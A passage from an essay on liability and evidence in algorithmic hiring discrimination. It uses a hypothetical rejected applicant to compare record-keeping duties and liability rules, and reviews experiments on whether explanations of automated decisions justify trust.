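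| A dated, runnable copy of every component, with its settings, any prompt and the cut-off | Which entries in a file changed the result | Developer and other suppliers; the deployer for the cut-off |
| What the recruiter saw, and any decision to overrule the software | Whether the score influenced the decision | Deployer |
| Applicants' protected characteristics, stored apart from their files | Whether there is a disparity at all | Often nobody |
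| The training data, the target, the training code and the random seeds | Which development choice produced a penalty | Developer |
| The tests each company ran, their results and who approved the release | What each company knew or could have known | Both |

The items in the first two rows are the minimum needed to find out why the software rejected a particular person. Without the parsed file, for example, nobody could discover that a parser had left a field blank. The training records matter less to Marta's claim against the manufacturer than to any division of fault between the two companies.

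Existing rules cover parts of the table. Federal rules require most American employers to keep job applications and other hiring records for a year, but they don't mention the model that scored the applications. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep automated-decision data for four years. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, and both providers and deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs need not contain everything in the table's first row. EU privacy law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a legislature that wants companies to keep applicants' files has to set a retention period and restrict the files' use to audits and legal claims.

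Without such a duty, a missing record usually disadvantages the claimant. If the developer overwrites its model before anyone complains, a US federal court will rarely hold that against it. A judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the developer had a duty to preserve it and destroyed it to keep it from the other side. Routine updates do not meet that condition, so Marta would have a score of 58 that nobody could reproduce.

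## Should liability depend on tracing the cause at all?

If nobody kept a copy of the software that gave Marta a score of 58, she can't prove what lowered her score, and under many rules she bears the loss. Some legal scholars and computer scientists would instead hold companies liable for unequal results, or for failing to prevent them, without requiring a claimant to trace the cause.

### The case against tracing

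Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that tracing the cause may be impossible for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent can act differently each time it runs, change as it deals with its users and adjust to new circumstances. Suppose the manufacturer used an agent that questions applicants and revises its own notes on what makes a good engineer. If it began to reject more women, the bias could have started in the training data, the manufacturer's settings or the notes, and each would have shaped the others. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that logs would help, because logs record inputs and outputs but not how the agent adapted.

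Marta's software, by contrast, is a fixed model, so it gives the same file the same score as long as somebody keeps a copy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that one company trains and others adapt, and calls tracing harm through them "an addressable technical challenge". Even with an agent, an auditor could run many invented applicants through it and measure the gap in results between men and women, though she might never be able to explain a particular rejection.

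Cost is often the bigger obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, warns that people and machines now contribute to harms in ways that are expensive to separate. If Marta would have to pay experts $80,000 to win $60,000, she won't sue, however good her case. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) adds that AI supply chains lack the modular parts that would make a failure easy to isolate.

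Requiring claimants to trace the cause also favours whoever holds the data. Canellas (2022) argues that this requirement gives decision-makers a reason to buy complex, opaque machines instead of reducing discrimination. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) agrees that claimants can't challenge what they can't see, but concludes that algorithms may still be better for equality because they make disparities easier to expose. Which of them is right depends on whether claimants can get access to the evidence. The objection is therefore about who has to prove the cause. A court could still require causation but presume it when a company failed to keep records. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the company controlled the logs.

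Tracing the cause also lets each contributor blame another. Cooper, Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues update Nissenbaum's 1996 list of excuses, which includes the claims that errors are inevitable and that the computer is at fault. Machine learning makes the first excuse more plausible, because a developer that promises 94% accuracy can describe any particular mistake as part of the expected 6%.

Jurors may accept the second excuse at the victim's expense. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidental harms among the victim, the user, the company that deployed an AI system and the system itself. About 36% gave the system a share. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the system's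 share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the system. The scenarios involved scams and lost data, not discrimination, but a victim assigned more of the fault usually receives less money.

The last objection is that tracing the cause focuses on past harm, when the aim is to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of how accident law affects precautions. On this view, liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one gives that party too little reason to do so. However, the prospect of being found to have caused harm can also make companies careful, which weakens the objection, but only if they expect claimants to succeed in proving causation.

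### Outcomes or intentions

Mukherjee and Chang would allocate liability by outcomes and by who controlled the design and use of a system beforehand. In high-impact areas, developers could face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, and organisations that deploy the systems would bear more responsibility than they do now. Companies that could show careful testing and monitoring would face less liability.

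Their example is an agent that learns to discriminate while screening job applicants. They argue that the employer might escape liability because software is not an employee whose wrongs the employer must answer for. This gap in liability is narrower than they suggest, because a disparate-impact claim does not require an employee's wrongdoing or anyone's intent, and they acknowledge that employers can be liable for a vendor's tool. The gap matters more for disparate treatment, which requires that someone intended to discriminate.

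Their proposal also applies only when the origin of a result remains unclear "after reasonable provenance practices". Someone must therefore try to trace the cause first, and a court must decide whether the attempt was good enough. They call for research into estimating human and machine contributions with Shapley values. Their rule is best understood as a fallback for when tracing fails.

Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that the chain of human choices behind an AI system never breaks. Someone chose what the system should optimise, and others chose its training data, the setting it works in, its instructions and how closely to supervise it. Each person is more responsible the more specifically they intended the result, or the more easily they could have foreseen that kind of harm. Hilbert compares a developer to the maker of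 a die, who chooses the odds but not the result of any roll.

On this account, the developer can't excuse itself by saying that nobody wrote a rule deducting 10 points from Marta's score. The developer chose to predict past managers' decisions, and it could have foreseen that the software would copy their preferences. Hilbert makes the same point about the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness.

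Hilbert considers causation as well as intention. He asks whose choice it was, whether that choice caused the harm and what share each party should bear. When an opaque model makes it too hard for a victim to show that the choice caused the harm, he would presume a defect and let the company rebut the presumption. He overstates how far courts have gone when he writes that the court in *Mobley* held a company liable for deploying screening software. Workday supplies the software, and the court has only let claims against it proceed.

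The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Mukherjee and Chang focus on how an agent reaches a result, which may be impossible to reconstruct, while Hilbert focuses on what someone chose at the start. A developer that can't explain why its agent rejected a particular woman can still be held responsible for the goal it set and for never checking the results.

### What the alternatives assume about causes

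Bertolini wants a single operator, the party that controls and profits from a high-risk system, to compensate victims without any inquiry into fault. The operator could then recover money from its suppliers. In Marta's case, the manufacturer would pay even if it had been careful.

Under strict liability, Marta would not have to show who was careless, but she would still have to connect the software to a harm. That is harder in discrimination than in a road accident. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car knows her leg is broken, and can prove that the car broke it without knowing why it swerved. Marta's rejection would look the same whether the score was biased or fair, so she would have to learn something about its cause to know that she had been wronged. Canellas avoids most of this difficulty by using unequal outcomes to identify discrimination.

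In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed another test, which places liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. His aim was to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Applying the test doesn't require finding out who caused a past accident, but it does require predicting what each possible precaution would achieve. In hiring, it may place liability on both the employer and the developer, since the employer can often find a disparity cheaply but only the developer can retrain the model.

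The test also assumes that companies respond to liability. Bertolini finds no evidence that Europe's 1985 product liability rules led manufacturers to invest more in safety, and thinks safety regulation and reputation influence them more. If he is right, the best argument for strict liability is that it compensates people who are harmed.

A duty of care sets a standard for a company's conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", with a company's choice of safeguards, human oversight and training constraints as evidence of whether it met that standard. The paper compares developers with the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), whose two tugs had no working radios, missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. An American appeals court held the owner liable although most tugs carried no radio. The judges still had to find that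 the lack of working radios caused the loss, since the captains would otherwise have heard the warning and sheltered. A regulator can fine a company for a missing precaution without showing that it caused harm, but a victim usually has to show this to get compensation. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a duty of reasonable care, but its replacement omits it, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

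Compensation funds require the least proof from each person. The American vaccine fund, which Hilbert offers as a model, as do Mukherjee and Chang, is funded by a tax on every dose and presumes causation for some injuries. According to Hilbert, about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for hiring could work similarly. At the manufacturer, 72 women fell below the cut-off, about 12 more than if women had passed at the men's rate. If the bias explains that excess and each lost interview is worth $60,000, the fund could pay all 72 women $10,000 each without identifying the 12 who lost interviews because of the bias. It would still require evidence that the bias, not some difference between the posts, accounted for the 12.

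*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that where nobody is provably at fault, people's own insurance is more efficient than making companies pay. That may suit medical bills, but it would be unfair for discrimination, because insurers set premiums by risk and the people most likely to suffer discrimination would pay the most for cover.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young questioned whether blame is the right response to some injustices. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness after a developer buys her building. Sandy can't afford a flat near her job, and when she finds one farther away, she can't pay the deposit. The landlords and agents follow the law and treat her decently. Young calls this structural injustice, and says that everyone whose ordinary actions help to sustain such a structure shares a responsibility to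 work with others to change it. She says people who have more power over the structure, or benefit more from it, should do more.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) applies a similar idea to algorithms, where a causal chain can produce injustice even though nobody along it deserves blame. One response is to change what a prediction leads to. For example, if courts shortened prison sentences and expanded social services, a reoffending risk score would do less damage. For women like Marta, the equivalent might be paid programmes for engineers returning from a career break.

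Choosing such a programme also requires causal knowledge, since someone has to predict that it would narrow the gap. Young didn't intend shared responsibility to replace liability where an identifiable party has done wrong. If it did replace liability, the manufacturer could blame society for its 12-point gap and carry on using the software.

### What companies would do without causal findings

A company that pays for every disparity will pay for some that it did not produce. Suppose women mostly applied for the manufacturer's harder post, where few applicants of either sex reach 70. A rule that looked only at overall pass rates would make the manufacturer pay for the resulting disparity. The manufacturer could then pay less by advertising less to women, which would defeat the rule's purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) similarly worried in *Inclusive Communities* that fear of lawsuits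 might stop private companies from building low-income housing.

A company that knows only the size of a gap may also fix the wrong thing. The quickest way to close the manufacturer's gap would be to add points to every woman's score, but Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by sex since 1991. The developer of the health algorithm could have collected more data about Black patients' costs without correcting the fault, which was the choice to predict costs.

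Courts also need to know the cause of a disparity to order a remedy. The Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that remedies should concentrate on removing the offending practice, and that any further measures should be race-neutral. A judge can't order a company to remove a practice that nobody has identified. But the search for a cause can stop at something the company can change, such as a cut-off score or a target variable.

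### One case under three rules

Suppose the only fault in Marta's software is that the developer trained it to predict whom past managers hired. Ten employers use it, and at each one a woman loses an interview and $60,000 because of the bias. An employer could discover the problem for $1,000 by having an engineer judge a sample of files without seeing names or scores, then comparing her judgements with the software's scores for men and women. It could then stop using the software and read every file itself for $20,000. The developer could spend $50,000 to correct the training target for all ten employers.

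| Rule | What Marta must prove | Who pays her | Who has reason to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault with causal proof | That a company was careless, and that this led to her rejection | Usually nobody; otherwise both companies | Neither |
| Strict liability for the deployer | That a biased score cost her the interview | The manufacturer | The manufacturer; the developer only if its customers leave or can recover money from it |
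| A duty to test | That a company skipped the test, and that testing would have got her the interview | Whichever company skipped it; nobody if both did it properly | Both |

Suppose that only 5% of the women can get the evidence they need under the fault rule, and that the developer pays $45,000 of each successful claim and the employer $15,000. The developer expects to pay $22,500 in total, less than the cost of correcting the target. Each employer expects to pay $750, less than the cost of the test. Neither has a financial reason to act, and 19 women in 20 bear their own loss. If better access to evidence let one woman in eight prove her case, the developer's expected payments would rise to $56,250, more than the cost of correcting the target. Each employer would still expect to pay only $1,875, far less than the $21,000 cost of testing the software and then reading every file itself.

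Strict liability makes the woman's task easier, so suppose half the claims succeed. Each employer now expects to pay $30,000, so it would save money by spending $21,000 to test the software and then read the files. If all ten do so, they spend $210,000 to avoid a fault that the developer could have corrected for $50,000. The developer owes the women nothing. If the employers could recover three quarters of what they paid from the developer, it would expect to pay $225,000 and would have good reason to correct the target. The employers would have to trace the fault to the developer to recover the money, but that dispute would be between companies that have the records and can afford the experts, and Marta would already have her money.

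Suppose companies have a duty to test, inspectors check one company in five, and the fine for skipping the test or ignoring its result is $30,000 for an employer and $300,000 for the developer. The expected fines are then $6,000 and $60,000. If its own test costs $5,000, the developer spends $55,000 on testing and correcting the target, because that is less than its expected fine. The employers then find nothing wrong, and Marta gets her interview. But if a proper test misses a bias, nobody compensates the woman it harms.

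The duty also has to specify the right test. If the law let the developer check only how well its scores predict managers' decisions, the biased software could pass easily. Whoever writes the rule has to know that the decisions the software is trained to predict can themselves be the source of the bias.

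## Does causal transparency give people good reason to trust automated decisions?

Even if the developer runs the right test, corrects its target and tells every applicant so, Marta still has to decide whether to believe the developer. Many companies and regulators hope that explaining automated decisions will lead people to trust them. Causal transparency, which means disclosing what caused a decision or disparity, looks like the most convincing kind of explanation, but an explanation can persuade people without giving them good reason to believe it.

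Trust is an attitude, which Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, describe as an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects a system to behave well. Trustworthiness depends on whether the system and the companies behind it will in fact behave well. People can trust software that discriminates and distrust software that doesn't, so an explanation gives them good reason to trust a system only if the explanation of a worse system would have discouraged their trust. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) similarly separates formal criteria of fairness from people's own sense that a decision was appropriate. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, borrow the terms "trust enforcement," for companies presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment," for companies giving people all the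 relevant facts and letting them decide.

### Why one score fell and why a group's scores are lower

Daniel, who is Black, applies to the manufacturer for a different job, for which the software considers applicants' addresses. He scores 63, and the company tells him, "Your score fell because of your address." Suppose this is true. When an auditor changes the address in his file, he scores 71 and gets an interview. The company's statement explains how the model reached its output and might even satisfy a legal right to an explanation.

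The sentence about the address doesn't explain why Black applicants as a group score lower than white ones. The developer's earlier customers may have avoided people from Daniel's part of the city, and the software may have learned to copy them. Or the manufacturer may have asked for people who live nearby, in a city where segregation had put most Black families on the far side. Ziosi and colleagues describe a longer history of this kind in credit, where segregation limited residents' access to loans, insurance and education, which led to the poverty and defaults that now make their zip codes look risky to lenders. Different people would be responsible in each case, but the sentence about the address would be equally true in all of them. Choosing between these histories takes the kind of pathway analysis that depends on a disputed causal graph.

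### Early experiments on explanations

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people in Britain fictional cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion. They wrote four styles of explanation:

- how much each input counted for or against the person
- how much an input would have to change to alter the result
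- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people in the same demographic categories

Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran two online studies. In the first online study, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people compared all four styles for the same decision, and the style mattered a good deal. They rated the similar-case explanations lowest. Marta will probably get one explanation from one company, so the first study is closer to her situation. Neither study tested whether an explanation described a real model faithfully, so the results concern only how people perceive explanations.

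In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained one model on the Florida COMPAS records and another on a version with most of the racial bias removed. They then asked 160 Americans to rate how fair the predictions were. Of the explanation styles tested, telling participants when a defendant would have got a different prediction had he been white best exposed the unequal treatment, but only to those who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the participants considered using race fair or neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair. General descriptions of how the model worked mostly reassured people who already trusted machine learning.

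Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they would get a qualification that leads to better-paid tasks, but assigned the results at random. In the 579 responses they analysed, workers told they had failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those told they had passed. Workers who saw that the algorithm made far more errors for some groups, such as 10.7% for women against 2.6% for men, rated it only 0.41 points less fair than workers who saw equal error rates. Telling workers that the organisation published details of the algorithm had no overall effect on ratings. But it made biased error rates lower the ratings by about half a point more, perhaps because people expect more of an organisation that claims to be open. This gives a company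 that knows its system is biased a reason not to publish such details.

### Outcomes and explanations

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people see algorithmic personnel decisions as less fair than human ones and trust them less. Explanations seem to help only modestly. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

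Esch and colleagues ran the largest recent test comparing the effects of outcomes and transparency, and they preregistered its design. They asked 929 people in Germany to take part in four simulated allocations, of work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants got the option they wanted about half the time. Some received no explanation, some a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and some a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The outcome predicted ratings of fairness and trust better than anything else. The researchers assessed the effect of transparency with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect. They treated values of 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against an effect, and all the values for transparency were 0.003 or less. They had expected transparency to matter more to people who did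 not get what they wanted, but it did not.

Two other large experiments found that explanations did make decisions seem fairer:

- *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, presented 4,250 people with decisions by public authorities. Individual reasons made the decisions seem fairer than abstract reasons or none. The effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases it closed the gap between the two.
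- *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) presented 921 people with four personnel selection scenarios. Explanations improved their view of the outcome, the process and the way the employer treated the applicant, whether a person or an AI had decided.

The most likely explanation for these differing results is that people respond to reasons about their own case and care much less about general information on how a system works. That would also explain why publishing details of the algorithm had no effect in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment. But both of the encouraging studies measured how fair the decisions seemed, so they can't show whether the reasons helped anyone tell a fair decision from an unfair one.

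Public trust is a poor measure of fairness because it depends partly on whether the decision goes in a person's favour. A man who gets an interview with a score of 72 has no reason to wonder about the women who scored 58, so a biased system could be popular with everyone it favours. A rejected applicant's distrust is equally poor evidence, because she would probably distrust a fair rejection too.

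### Detection and reassurance

An explanation that works as evidence should lower people's trust when it reveals something bad, and sometimes it does. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was uneven and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal.

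The experiment closest to Daniel's case is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Among the applicants each participant saw, the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

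Participants whose chart showed gender recognised the bias more often than those without a chart, but participants whose chart showed the university did not. In both versions, participants with a chart approved fewer women than those without one, so the explanation made their decisions less equal even when it helped them see that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

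Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model was biased, and told some of those in the university version which universities were associated with women. The table gives the results for the university version. Its first row compares people with and without a chart, and the other two compare the same people before and after the disclosures.

| What participants received | Did they recognise the bias more? | Did their decisions become more equal? |
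|---|---|---|
| The chart | No | No, they became less equal |
| The disclosures about the bias and the universities | Yes | No clear change |
| The chart and the disclosures | Yes | Yes |

The combination that worked told people both how the model used an input and how that input was connected to a group. Daniel learned only how the model used an input. The connection to the group was only a correlation, and the researchers could state it confidently because they had created it.

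A more recent study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), reports that explanations can make people's own decisions fairer, but its figures don't support that conclusion. In the study, 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. For each participant, they calculated the gap between the denial rates for Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The gap averaged 27.1 points for people deciding alone, 18.8 with the AI and 14.4 with the AI and the chart.

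But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Tossing a fair coin for every candidate would produce average gaps of 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points, which almost exactly match the racial gaps that Daish and colleagues found. They had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions and found the version with the chart hardest to use.

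Few of these studies test causal explanations as such. Some gave people causal information about the model, such as the statement that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white, or Binns and colleagues' statements about how far an input would have to change to alter the decision. But none of the experiments gave people a causal account of why groups fare differently, and Atf and Lewis's breakdown of the methods in their 90 studies does not list causal explanations. So nobody yet knows whether such an account would help people judge a system or only reassure them.

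### How explanations mislead

A tool that lists "women's society: −10" describes how the software scores applicants, but a reader may think it shows that members of such societies make worse engineers. Most explanation methods examine a finished model from outside, and Atf and Lewis note that such methods generally do not describe causal relationships. The misreading may also make a biased system seem fairer. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports earlier findings that people think it fairer to use information if they believe it is causally related to the outcome. A reader who took the 10 points as evidence about job performance might therefore find the penalty reasonable.

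Methods can also explain the same prediction differently. Many tools divide a score among its inputs with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that can also divide blame, and Ziosi and colleagues note that different ways of calculating it can give different answers. For example, software might take off 10 points for a career break and ignore part-time work. If one applicant in five has had a break, and those applicants are also the only ones who have worked part-time, the average applicant loses 2 points and someone with a break ends up 8 points below average. A calculation that treats the two inputs as independent attributes all 8 points to the break. One that accounts for the two always occurring together attributes 4 points to each, even though the software never uses part-time work. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that the first kind of calculation is more informative about the model's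 mechanics and the second about the process that produced the data. An employer accused of penalising career breaks would probably prefer to show a court the second, because it attributes less of the penalty to the break.

A company could also build a system to produce innocent-looking explanations. Some popular tools probe a system by altering a person's file many times and recording how the prediction changes. The altered files often look unlike real ones, so a dishonest developer could program the system to recognise them and leave out the penalty. The explanation would then be accurate for the altered files but wrong for Marta. Researchers call the use of explanations to make an unfair system look fair "fairwashing".

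Readers seem to be poor at noticing misleading explanations. In an experiment in *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted AI output almost as much when the explanations were deliberately misleading as when they were honest. Most based their trust more on the explanation itself than on the facts or their view of the AI system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) points to one reason. Explanations written by a language model raised people's trust ratings by 0.255 points on average, and 0.239 points of that increase came from their feeling that they understood the system better. A clear, well-written false explanation could produce the same feeling.

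### What would make trust warranted

People have better reason to trust an explanation if somebody outside the company can check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve people's use of AI advice only when they help people verify it, and notes that in many experiments explanations made people rely on AI less appropriately. Marta can't verify a claim about her score, but an auditor can if they are able to rerun her file and choose the tests. She can then rely on the auditor's work, just as airline passengers who know nothing about engines can rely on independent inspectors.

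Claims about why groups fare differently are harder to check. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) points out that nobody can prove a causal model correct, although data can refute some models, so anyone who offers one has to state its assumptions and let others challenge them. Its example is the Uber crash in Arizona. In one plausible causal diagram, the safety driver directly influences the car's path. In another, she has no influence on the path and so can't be accountable for it. A company that publishes a single causal diagram of its hiring process, without the assumptions behind it, gives people very little to check.

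People also need a way to contest a decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 267 people judged fictional loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. The chance to appeal could make a procedure seem fairer even if no appeal ever succeeded, so the outcomes of appeals are better evidence of trustworthiness. The manufacturer could publish how many appeals it receives and how many it upholds. If Marta's appeal revealed the penalty for the women's society, a trustworthy company would remove the penalty for everyone and reconsider the women it had already rejected.

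Finally, someone has to answer for errors. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* draws on a definition of accountability as a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to people who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The consequences give people reason to believe the explanation, because a company that will face them for a false account has a reason to give a true one. That would hold even if accountability did not change how much people trusted the company.

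The evidence that accountability itself raises trust is thin and mostly indirect:

- Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that the profile of the person who intervenes in an automated decision affects how able, well-meaning and honest people think that person is. Perceived ability and integrity then affect how fair the decision seems.
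- In Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, biased error rates lowered fairness ratings by about a point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had. People may have suspected that an outside company cared less about them.
- Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool mainly because researchers, and not a business, had made it. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to them.

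In all three cases people were responding to who stood behind a system, but none of the studies varied whether that party would face consequences for a mistake. Research on how lay people assign blame suggests that they care whether a developer tested its product, but blaming a company after a harm is different from trusting it beforehand. Researchers could test directly whether accountability affects trust by giving all participants the same rejection and explanation, then telling half of them that an independent auditor had checked the explanation and that the company must compensate anyone it wrongly rejected.
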